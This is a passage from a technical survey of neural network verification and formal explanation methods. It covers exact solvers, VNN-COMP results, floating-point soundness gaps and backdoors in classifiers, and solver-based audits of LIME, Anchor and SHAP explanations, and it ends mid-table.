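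### Exact search with a general solver

Early exact methods translated the network into a problem that existing solvers could handle. Dutta and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming for the exact step of their range analysis. A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, output y and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, the inequalities are

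y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y to equal z, and δ = 0 forces y to be 0. The solver answers the question about x1 by minimising 0.75 + x2 − y, and finds a minimum of 0.25.

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible y is 0.75(z + 0.5), which is the upper line from linear bound propagation, and the minimum is again 0. Mixed-integer solvers usually solve this relaxed problem first and then branch on δ, so they also search by cases. Some tools start by computing bounds that take little computation to identify the stable neurons, which need no δ.

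In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which treats verification as a satisfiability problem. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) looks for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The user gives it the conditions that a counterexample to the claim would meet, in this case x1 = 1, x2 and x3 between 0 and 1, and f ≤ 0. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the claim is proved. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear inequalities to repair values that violate a ReLU, and it splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT, a current verifier, combines bounds with conflict learning, a technique from satisfiability solvers that records failed combinations of cases so that the search does not repeat them.

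The table compares the methods for ReLU networks, assuming exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

| Method | Result for x1 = 1 | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | f ≥ −0.75, undecided | yes | no |
| Linear bound propagation | f ≥ 0, undecided | yes | no |
| Branch and bound | f ≥ 0.25, proved | yes | yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | minimum of f is 0.25, proved | yes | yes |
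| SMT | no input with f ≤ 0, proved | yes | yes |

### What current verifiers can solve

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on the same problems with a time limit for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and an extended track had six more benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the previous edition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones.

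α,β-CROWN won both tracks in 2026. It solved 94 per cent of the regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92 per cent. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in 2025, the best tools combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

Results from SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, suggest how much splitting adds. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples with gradients and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, but never splits. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it proved 54 properties, while three tools that do split each solved the entire benchmark, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. On a malware benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems, so bounds alone can be enough for some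 networks and regions.

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. It solved 123 of 200 problems on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, but that benchmark excluded problems that simple linear bounds could prove. It solved 38 of 60 problems on a new benchmark of image classifiers trained to be verifiable. That benchmark deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

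One entrant, SobolBox, used only queries. It samples the inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. This range may be narrower than the true one, but never wider, so its developer describes such proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox solved every problem in two benchmarks whose networks have two and four inputs. On a benchmark with 30 inputs, it found 203 of 662 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, which uses gradients, found all of them. SobolBox also gave two incorrect answers on a benchmark of image-generating networks.

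A tool can also give wrong answers because of programming errors, even if its method is sound. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN (once) and NeuralSAT (94 times). Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The rules discourage guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

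However, the competition can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full marks because no tool refuted any of them. ACT may be better on these networks, but the proposers warn that their benchmark is unlikely to expose unsound verifiers because they removed most problems with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

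### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

The calculations above use exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, representable numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart.

Rounding can invalidate the proof about x1. Suppose someone extends the example network with a ReLU neuron that adds 2²⁴ to the score and an output layer that subtracts it again. In real arithmetic, the output doesn't change, so the proof that f is at least 0.25 still holds. In single precision, the input (1, 1, 0) has a score of 1.25, and adding 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ + 2 after rounding. The final score is 2, so the network still accepts the input. The input (1, 1, 1) has a score of 0.25, which is rounded away when 2²⁴ is added. Its final score is 0, so the network rejects it although x1 = 1.

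Rounding affects verifiers too. Mixed-integer solvers generally work in floating point, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) cites occasional wrong results from Reluplex and from MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. DeepPoly guards against rounding errors by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. Luna does not, and its developers state that its guarantees hold only up to floating-point rounding. Even a verifier with no rounding errors of its own proves a statement about the network in exact real arithmetic, while the program that runs rounds its calculations.

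Jia and Rinard turned this difference into an attack that doesn't change the weights. They trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist small changes, then dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove its classification robust. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ or less would have changed the result. They then used the verifier to find an image in the perturbation region with nearly the lowest margin, and added tiny random changes to it until the running network misclassified it. They produced such image pairs for five ways of computing the same convolution in the machine learning library PyTorch. The attack refutes MIPVerify's claims, but it needs an input chosen to lie almost exactly on the verifier's boundary.

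An attacker who controls the weights can do far more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built backdoors that respond to the order or precision of additions. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. A neuron that computes this sum can therefore switch the network's behaviour according to the precision in use. Another of their networks classified 98.11 per cent of MNIST test images correctly when a graphics processor handled them in batches of ten, but only 0.11 per cent when the same processor handled them one at a time, because the software added the numbers in a different order.

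Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. All of them missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest backdoor triggered by the order of addition, although none of the eight environments in the study activated the second backdoor. They prove that interval arithmetic does not generally cover every possible order of addition, even when it rounds outward, and show that CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness.

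For networks that nobody has tampered with, the practical risk seems much smaller. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change with the input. It certifies an image if the margin exceeds L · ε, where ε is the size of the permitted change. On three ordinary image classifiers, a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual values of ε. It found some for specially constructed inputs, but only for changes of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

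Murray then added biases of a million or more to the last hidden layer of each network and cancelled them in the output layer, much like the 2²⁴ in the example. The MNIST network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, but the search refuted 24 of the network's 9,549 certificates. It also refuted 370 of the CIFAR-10 network's certificates, or 7.9 per cent. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples.

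If the deployed network always uses the same precision and order of operations, a verifier can make its proof hold for that network by following the same order exactly and rounding its bounds outward. Szász and colleagues expect practical solutions to need strong assumptions of this kind. Another option is to quantise the network so that it computes with integers or fixed-point numbers. This avoids floating-point errors, but the proof must then cover the quantised network.

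Murray instead calculates how far the floating-point outputs can deviate from the real-valued ones anywhere in the region, and requires the margin to exceed L · ε by enough to cover that deviation. The check takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It also rejected a few valid certificates, and more on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements of the network recovered most of the valid ones. Murray verified the theory with a proof assistant, but not the program that implements it, and the experiments cover only fully connected networks. For deeper models, *TAO* (2025) describes carrying rounding bounds through the whole network as impractical and bounds each operation separately.

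Competition organisers face the same problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and a fixed version of the software computes the output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof.

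The same reasoning applies to the proof about x1. In the original network, single-precision rounding errors are around 10⁻⁷, far too small to affect a proven margin of 0.25. In the version that adds and subtracts 2²⁴, a single rounding can change the score by up to 1, so the proof would fail a check that accounts for rounding.

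## Testing sampled explanations against an exact encoding of the classifier

An exact solver proved that x1 = 1 is enough for acceptance by searching for a rejected input with x1 = 1 and finding none. The same search can test an explanation that LIME or Anchor produced from samples. The solver needs an exact encoding of the classifier, a set of logical and arithmetic conditions that reproduces the classifier's decision on every input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used such encodings to check sampled explanations, correct the wrong ones and shorten those with unnecessary features. They count an explanation as correct only if every possible input that shares its feature values gets the same decision.

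### Validate, repair and refine

Validating an explanation takes one solver call, which either finds a counterexample or proves the explanation sufficient. For the rule x3 = 0 in the three-input network, the solver can return the known counterexample (0, 0, 0).

Repair turns a refuted explanation into a sufficient set. It starts with all the features, which are always sufficient together, and tries to drop them one at a time. A feature goes if the solver proves that the remaining ones are still sufficient. Repair tests the features outside the original explanation first, which gives those inside it a better chance of surviving. For {x3}, it works as follows:

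1. Try dropping x1. With x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, the score is x1 + 0.25, which is always positive, so x1 goes.
2. Try dropping x2. This would leave {x3}, which (0, 0, 0) refutes, so x2 stays.
3. Try dropping x3. This would leave {x2}, but the network rejects (0, 1, 1) with a score of −0.75, so x3 stays.

The repaired explanation, {x2, x3}, is subset-minimal but isn't the smallest sufficient set, because {x1} alone also suffices. Repair dropped x1 in step 1 because x2 and x3 were still present and together guaranteed the decision. If it had tried x2 first, it would have returned {x1}, which shares no features with the original explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore don't promise that a repair will stay close to the original. Finding the closest sufficient set is probably a harder kind of problem, whereas repair needs only one solver call per feature.

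Refinement removes any unnecessary features from an explanation that passes validation. It uses the same procedure as repair but starts from the explanation instead of the full set of features. For example, {x1, x3} is sufficient. Removing x1 would leave the refuted set {x3}, so refinement keeps x1, but it can remove x3, leaving {x1}. Ignatiev and colleagues put all three procedures into a tool called XPlainer, which can also search for a smallest sufficient set, though that search takes an exponential number of steps in the worst case.

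### An audit of LIME and Anchor on boosted trees

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the procedures on boosted trees, not on neural networks. A boosted-tree model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree checks a few features and, depending on their values, adds a number to the score of one class. The model predicts the class with the highest total. The encoding has one condition for every path through a tree, such as "if the animal has feathers, this tree contributes 0.2853", and one sum for each class. XPlainer passes these conditions to Z3, an SMT solver.

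A toy model for classifying animals illustrates a typical failure. It has one tree for each of its seven classes, and each tree tests a single feature. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. But a toad from the same data set also has none of these, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. Two of the four features, hair and teeth, can't affect any decision, because no tree tests them.

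Repair dropped hair and teeth, kept the absence of milk and fins, and added four features: no feathers, a backbone, no legs and a tail. With these six features fixed, "reptile" scores 0.029 if the animal is venomous and −0.0445 if it isn't. Every other class scores −0.0537 or less, so "reptile" wins in both cases. The pit viper's venom raises its reptile score but isn't needed for the decision.

The full audit used five data sets about people:

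- *adult*: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year
- *lending*: whether a loan will turn out bad
- *recidivism*: whether someone released from prison will reoffend
- *compas*: reoffending again, with data known for racial bias in the scoring of defendants
- *german*: whether a person is a good credit risk

For each data set, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model with 50 trees per class, each three questions deep. They then explained every distinct case with LIME and with Anchor, and checked the explanations with XPlainer. LIME requires the number of features to be set in advance, so they used the size of a subset-minimal sufficient set that XPlainer had already found. In the table, "refuted" means that a counterexample exists, "redundant" means that the explanation is sufficient but at least one feature can be removed, and "minimal" means that it is sufficient and every feature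 is needed.

| Data set | Cases | LIME refuted | LIME redundant | LIME minimal | Anchor refuted | Anchor redundant | Anchor minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
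| german | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Over all 15,467 cases, the solver refuted about 61 per cent of LIME's explanations and 64 per cent of Anchor's. Anchor did worse on four of the five data sets, although its designers presented it as an improvement on LIME. However, LIME had an advantage because it was given a suitable explanation size.

Anchor's explanations failed mostly because they were too short. On *german*, they contained 2.2 of the 21 features on average, while the subset-minimal sets from XPlainer contained 9.0. On *lending*, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4. The lending model's decisions usually depend on only one or two features, so a rule that Anchor finds by sampling is much more likely to include all of them.

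The checks took little time. On *adult*, Anchor took 0.20 seconds per explanation, validation 0.17 seconds and repair 0.41 seconds. *German* was the hardest data set, with 1.33 seconds for validation, 8.26 seconds for a repair and 63 seconds for a smallest sufficient set. An exact check is therefore practical for boosted trees of this size, but these times are weak evidence about neural networks, which are harder to encode and solve.

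The best evidence for ordinary neural networks is still the image experiment by Bassan and colleagues. They tested Anchor and SIS, which both rely on sampling, and at most a quarter of each method's explanations were sufficient.

### Counting the exceptions

These audits count an explanation as refuted even if it fails on only one of a million matching inputs, whereas Anchor's formal definition permits exceptions. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) defends the stricter test by quoting the paper that introduced Anchor, which describes an anchor as a rule for which changes to the other features "do not matter". Read literally, this means that the rule is sufficient for the prediction. The audits therefore refute Anchor's informal description, but testing the formal definition requires knowing how many exceptions there are.

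*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) estimated this for binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is either 1 or −1. A neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Because that sum is always a whole number, rounding the threshold up to the next whole number doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. Each neuron therefore tests whether at least k of its inputs equal their weights. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 if a − b + c is at least 0.4, where a, b and c are each 1 or −1. The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1 are true. A formula in ordinary true/false logic can express this test, and combining the formulas for all neurons gives an exact encoding of the network.

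A satisfiability solver determines whether such a formula has any solution, while a model counter determines how many it has ("model" here means a solution of the formula, not a classifier). If every combination of feature values has equal weight, a rule's precision is the number of matching inputs that get the same decision divided by the number of all matching inputs, so a model counter can compute it with two counts. If each feature in the three-input network could only be 0 or 1, four inputs would match the rule x3 = 0. The network accepts all of them except (0, 0, 0), so the precision would be 75 per cent. The same network and rule have a precision of 96.875 per cent when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Changing the distribution lowers the precision because (0, 0, 0) now makes up a quarter of the matching inputs.

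Exact counting was too slow even for small networks, so Narodytska and colleagues used ApproxMC3, an approximate counter. ApproxMC3 adds random conditions, each removing about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If four solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096.

They trained one network on each of the *adult*, *lending* and *recidivism* data sets. Each network had three internal blocks and an average of 25 neurons per layer. The formula for *adult* had about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. They ran Anchor with a threshold of 95 per cent on 300 randomly chosen inputs from each test set, and compared the precision it reported with the precision they computed by counting.

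Anchor reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three data sets. The counted precision was lower by an average of 0.34 on *adult*, 0.25 on *recidivism* and 0.13 on *lending*, so it was roughly 0.65, 0.74 and 0.86. Narodytska and colleagues then counted only inputs that match the rule and differ from the explained case in at most half of the remaining features. This narrowed the average gap to 0.20 on *adult*, 0.21 on *recidivism* and 0.08 on *lending*. The average counted precision was below Anchor's own threshold in all six comparisons.

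The theoretical guarantee behind these counts is weak. With the study's settings, each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with a probability of at least 80 per cent. Even when both counts are within that bound, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of up to 3.24, which is more than the factor of about 1.5 between 0.99 and 0.65. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on the counter's measured accuracy. Earlier measurements found an error of about 3.7 per cent, and their own preliminary experiments gave similar results. With errors of that size in both counts, the true value for *adult* would lie between about 0.60 and 0.70.

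A bigger problem is that Anchor's precision figure and the counted one refer to different distributions. For tabular data, Anchor takes the features outside the rule from real rows of the data set, whereas the counter weights every combination equally. The discrepancy therefore shows how much the precision falls when the other features can take any combination of values. It isn't evidence that Anchor estimated its own precision badly.

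Queries alone would also have been enough for the comparison without a neighbourhood. About 4,600 uniformly drawn inputs that match a rule would estimate its precision to within 0.02 at 95 per cent confidence. Narodytska and colleagues acknowledge that sampling would be very efficient in this case. They chose counting because it also works when further conditions restrict the inputs and most random samples would violate them.

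### Inputs that cannot occur

Many of the combinations of feature values in these audits are impossible. In the *adult* data, for example, one feature records a person's marital status and another their relationship to the family. A solver that treats the two as independent can refute an explanation using an impossible counterexample, such as an unmarried husband.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) excludes such combinations with rules learned from the training data. For each feature, its program looks for if-then rules that predict the feature's value from the other features with no exceptions in the data. One such rule is "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". The solver receives the rules as extra conditions, so any counterexample must satisfy them. A set of feature values is now sufficient if every input that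 has those values and satisfies the rules gets the same decision.

In the three-input network, suppose x1 + x2 is at least 0.5 for every input that can occur. This excludes the counterexample (0, 0, 0). With x3 = 0, the lowest possible score is then 0.25, so {x3} becomes sufficient. The repair {x2, x3} was longer only because it also had to cover inputs that this condition rules out.

Yu and colleagues prove the general result that every subset-minimal sufficient set contains one that is subset-minimal under the rules, and the set it contains is often smaller. For binarized networks, the average size of the smallest sufficient set fell from 7.51 to 3.00 features on *adult*, from 7.01 to 4.01 on *recidivism*, and from 4.36 to 2.49 on *lending*.

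Background rules have the opposite effect on explanations of what would have to change, making them longer. For *adult*, the smallest set of features that must change to flip a binarized network's decision grew from 1.40 to 2.15 features on average. In one example, changing a man's marital status from separated to married flips a prediction that he earns less than $50,000. But he is listed as "not in family", and under one rule such men are separated, so a realistic change has to include the relationship as well as the marital status.

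Yu and colleagues also repeated the audit of sampled explanations with and without these rules. They took 24 public data sets and divided numeric features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions. Their binarized networks came in three sizes, the largest with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 24 neurons, and had an average test accuracy of about 80 per cent. For LIME and SHAP, they treated the features whose attributions supported the decision as the explanation. The table gives the average percentage of explanations that passed.

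| Explainer | Binarized networks, no rules | Binarized networks, with rules | Boosted trees, no rules | Boosted trees, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2% | 47.9% | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP | 58.9% | 95.0% | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| Anchor | 6.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% |

Most of Anchor's failures on binarized networks disappear when counterexamples must satisfy the known rules. The objection to the earlier audits is largely right, because many of the failures they counted depended on combinations that never occur in the data. But 30 per cent of Anchor's explanations and more than half of LIME's still have a counterexample that satisfies every known rule.

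SHAP may lead partly because its explanations are longer. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so longer explanations are more likely to pass. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained features that the solver could remove.

The exact method was also faster than sampling on these small networks. It found a sufficient set in about 0.2 seconds, while Anchor took 11 seconds, LIME 16 seconds and SHAP three minutes. This advantage depends on the network's size and type, and would not hold for the image networks for which Bassan and colleagues reported hours of proof time.

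### Where the background rules can fail

A guarantee that relies on background rules covers only inputs that obey them. In the three-input example, the rules exclude (0.1, 0.1, 0), which the network rejects with a score of −0.05. If such an input occurred anyway, the explanation {x3} would be wrong for it, even though the proof was correct.

The rules of Yu and colleagues have no exceptions in the training data but can have some elsewhere. On held-out data, the rules were correct for about 99 per cent of cases on average. But each data set has about 2,000 rules, so the share of real cases that violate at least one could be much larger than 1 per cent, and it can't be calculated from the accuracy of individual rules. Unusual applicants are more likely to break a rule than typical ones, so the guarantee may not cover the people whose cases most need an explanation.

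Yu and colleagues reduce this risk in two ways. Users can discard rules that fail too often on separate test data. For each explanation, the program can also find a subset-minimal list of rules that the proof needs, by removing rules one at a time and checking with the solver whether the explanation still holds. A person can then judge the few that remain, and the guarantee holds even for inputs that break the other rules. In the example, the proof for {x3} would come with the condition that x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, which someone who knows the data could accept or reject.

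Marques-Silva concedes that the first audit treated all inputs as possible and that the results with background rules are less negative. He still concludes that explainers that don't use a model's internals should not be used where trust matters. The evidence supports this conclusion for users who need a guarantee, but less strongly for users who want a rule that works in nearly all ordinary cases. Neither audit measured how well the rules work in ordinary cases, because the solver was used only to find exceptions and the counter weighted common and rare inputs equally.

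Querying the classifier on real cases that match the rule and were not used to find it would test Anchor's formal guarantee more directly. However, long rules may match too few real cases for this test, and it could not rule out exceptions that someone might deliberately look for. An exact encoding is more useful when matching cases are scarce or when such exceptions matter.

### Counts that come with a proof

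All of these audits depend on the solver or counter having no bugs. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with tools that produce a certificate with each answer. A separate, formally verified program checks the certificate, so users don't have to trust the solver itself.

Certifying a count involves more than certifying a yes-or-no answer. The certificate records how many halving conditions the counter added and lists the solutions that remained. The checker confirms that each one is a solution and then verifies a proof that there are no others. It can't certify that the random conditions left a representative number of solutions, so the final count is still correct only with a certain probability.

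Earlier tools translated every neuron into many small clauses, which could produce formulas with millions of variables for networks of a few hundred neurons. Yang and colleagues built the "at least k of these" condition directly into the solver, the counter and the checker. They tested the tools on 960 problems, each of which involved counting the inputs that lie within a given distance of an original input and get a different decision. With a limit of 5,000 seconds each for counting and checking, the new tools produced fully certified counts for 827 problems (86 per cent). The previous certified counter did so for 41 (4 per cent) and took 218 times as long on the problems that both finished. The new solver also certified 124 of the 125 cases in which no such input exists.

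During development, the checks exposed a bug in the solver's handling of the new conditions. Yang and colleagues say that the bug would have been hard to find with conventional testing. In an audit of explanations, a similar bug could make the solver approve a set that is not sufficient.

The benchmark tests robustness rather than explanations, but checking an explanation is a similar problem because both concern inputs in a defined region that get a different decision. An auditor could replace the distance limit with the conditions of an Anchor rule and obtain a certified estimate of the rule's exceptions. By default, the estimate is guaranteed only to within a factor of 1.8, as in the study of Anchor's precision, so separating 99 per cent from 95 per cent precision would require counting the exceptions directly or using a tighter tolerance. For instance, if a counter estimates that a rule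 has 1,000 exceptions among a million matching inputs, its precision would be above 99.8 per cent even if the estimate were off by a factor of 1.8.

The encoding of a binarized network also contains no floating-point arithmetic, so it avoids rounding errors. Yang and colleagues consider this kind of counting beyond what verifiers for more general networks can do. For ReLU networks, it is therefore usually more practical to check whether any exception exists than to count the exceptions.

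## Finding features that provably fix a decision

The repair procedure above can also start without an explanation. It then builds a sufficient set directly, and queries serve only to help make the set smaller and the search faster.

### Freeing one feature at a time

A feature is free if it may take any value in the perturbation region, and held if it keeps its present value. The deletion algorithm begins with every feature held and goes through them in some order:

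1. Take the next feature and ask the verifier whether the decision can change when this feature and all the free ones vary together.
2. If the verifier proves that it cannot, free the feature. Otherwise, hold it permanently.
3. After the last feature, return the held ones.

The result is sufficient because the algorithm frees a feature only after proving that the decision stays the same whatever values that feature and the already free features take. The last successful proof therefore covers exactly the features that are free at the end. If no proof succeeds, the result contains every feature, which is always sufficient.

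If the verifier is complete, the result is also subset-minimal. When the algorithm tested each feature i in the result, the verifier found a counterexample that changes only i and features that were already free. Those features stay free, so the result without i is not sufficient. Removing more features only allows more changes, so no proper subset of the result is sufficient.

An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". The algorithm then keeps the feature fixed even though it has no counterexample, so the resulting feature set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

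As in the repair of {x3}, the order matters. For the input (1, 1, 0) of the three-input network, with the whole cube as the region, two orders give different results:

| Step | Order x2, x3, x1 | Order x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x2: score is at least 0.75, so free it | x1: score is at least 0.25, so free it |
| 2 | x3: score is at least 0.25, so free it | x2: the network rejects (0, 0, 0), so hold it |
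| 3 | x1: the network rejects (0, 0, 0), so hold it | x3: the network rejects (0, 1, 1), so hold it |
| Result | {x1} | {x2, x3} |

The four orders that start with x2 or x3 return {x1}, and the two that start with x1 return {x2, x3}.

### From small tables to images and text

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) introduced this approach for neural networks. It encoded each network as a mixed-integer program and let free features take any possible value. The main test used 12 data sets with 9 to 32 features and networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. On average, an explanation took less than a second to compute and contained about 60 per cent of the features. For US Congress voting records, the average was 4.6 of 16 votes. In nine of the data sets, however, at least one case needed every feature.

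They also searched for smallest sufficient sets by collecting counterexamples. For each counterexample, a sufficient set must include at least one of the features it changes. The search tries the smallest set that meets this condition for all counterexamples found so far, and the solver either proves that set sufficient or returns another counterexample.

In the example, with no features fixed, the solver might return (0, 0, 0), which changes x1 and x2. If the search then tries fixing {x2}, the solver might return (0, 1, 1), which changes x1 and x3. x1 is the only feature changed both times, and the solver proves that fixing {x1} is sufficient.

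This search finished within half an hour on only 9 of the 12 data sets. On hepatitis data with 19 features, it reduced the average explanation from 11.4 features to 9.4, but took 2.9 seconds per case instead of 0.06.

Images were much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3. Each subset-minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average and contained about 500 of the 784 pixels. The search for a smallest set found none within an hour.

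The order also determined which part of the image the explanation showed. Going through the pixels from the top left to the bottom right kept mostly pixels in the lower part of the image. The resulting explanation is logically correct but gives people little idea of why the network recognised the digit. Freeing the pixels furthest from the centre first, or the dark ones first, produced different explanations.

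Restricting how far the free features may move can make explanations smaller. La Malfa and colleagues did this for sentiment classifiers in 2021. According to *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), each free word could change only to one of its k nearest neighbours, the words that the classifier represents with the most similar numbers. La Malfa and colleagues also considered a ball of radius ε around the word's own numbers, but found it more cumbersome for text. Their method can give each feature a penalty and look for the sufficient set with the lowest total.

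*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) presents a method for finding a subset-minimal explanation that provably approximates the smallest one. The method uses the verifier to calculate lower and upper bounds on the smallest size. Any sufficient set gives an upper bound. Counterexamples can give a lower bound, because if two of them change no feature in common, a sufficient set needs at least two features. The method also treats bundles of features as units, which makes the explanations shorter and easier to interpret.

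### Choosing the order with queries

Wu and colleagues' tool VeriX uses queries to choose the order. It changes one feature at a time, either setting it to zero or reversing it within its range, and measures how much the score of the chosen class falls. It then frees features from the least to the most sensitive. In the example, reversing x1 or x3 lowers the score by 1, while reversing x2 lowers it by only 0.5, so VeriX would start with x2 and end with {x1}, the smallest sufficient set.

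Any attribution can provide such an order. The values from LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, also put x2 first. A misleading score can make the final explanation larger or the search slower, but it can't make the explanation wrong, because the verifier still has to approve every feature that the algorithm frees.

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on MNIST with a network of two hidden layers of ten neurons, allowing each free pixel to change by up to 5 per cent of its range. With the sensitivity order, the average explanation had 181 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute, compared with 294 pixels and 157 seconds for random orders. For a small convolutional network that classifies traffic signs from GTSRB, with a limit of 0.5 per cent, the average explanation had 357 of 1,024 pixels with the sensitivity order and 384 with random orders. Each sign took about 14 minutes with either method.

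Completeness also made a difference. When VeriX used only the bounds from DeepPoly, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331.

Queries can also replace some of the algorithm's calls to the verifier. An adversarial search, which follows gradients or tries many inputs, may find a counterexample before the verifier attempts a proof. With a complete verifier, each held feature corresponds to one counterexample. For a 181-pixel explanation of a digit, a search could therefore resolve up to 181 of the 784 checks, and the other 603 need proofs.

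VeriX returns these counterexamples with the explanation. For a handwritten 1, they show which pixels rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2. Many of these pixels are in the black background, because turning them white could produce another digit.

In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues ran a query-based test of Anchor. They combined each of its explanations with 1,000 other images from the same data set and checked whether the prediction changed. The prediction stayed the same for all 1,000 images in only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. VeriX's explanations are proven, but only for changes of up to 5 per cent for digits and 0.5 per cent for traffic signs. The test of Anchor allowed far larger changes, so these proofs do not guarantee that VeriX's explanations would have passed it.

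### Better orders and fewer proofs

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriX+, a tool that improves both parts of the method. It orders the features using range analysis instead of individual queries. For each feature, it computes a lower bound on the score of the chosen class when only that feature varies within ε. Features with the highest lower bounds come first, because changing them appears to reduce the score least.

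In the example, linear bounds give 0.75 for x2 and 0.25 for both x1 and x3, so x2 comes first again. Interval arithmetic gives 0.25 for all three because of the dependency problem. Looser bounds can therefore produce a worse order, but they can't make the explanation wrong.

VeriX+ also frees features in batches. It splits the list in half and checks whether the first half can vary together with the features already free. If so, one proof frees all of them, and the tool moves on to the second half. If not, it splits the first half again. With a complete verifier, this gives the same explanation as going through the list one feature at a time, because the original algorithm would also have freed every feature in a batch that can vary safely.

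For an input with 784 pixels, this binary search needs two verifier calls if every pixel can be free and 1,295 if none can. The original algorithm needs 784 in both cases. Binary search saves the most time when many consecutive features in the list are unnecessary, which a good order makes more likely.

Each check can involve several proofs, one for every other class that might overtake the chosen one. VeriX+ starts with the class with the second-highest score, since a counterexample is most likely there and would end the check early. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, this change alone reduced the average time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

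The table compares VeriX with VeriX+ using binary search. Image sizes are in pixels, and IMDB sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Data and network | ε | VeriX size | VeriX time | VeriX+ size | VeriX+ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 5% | 187 | 92 s | 180 | 28 s |
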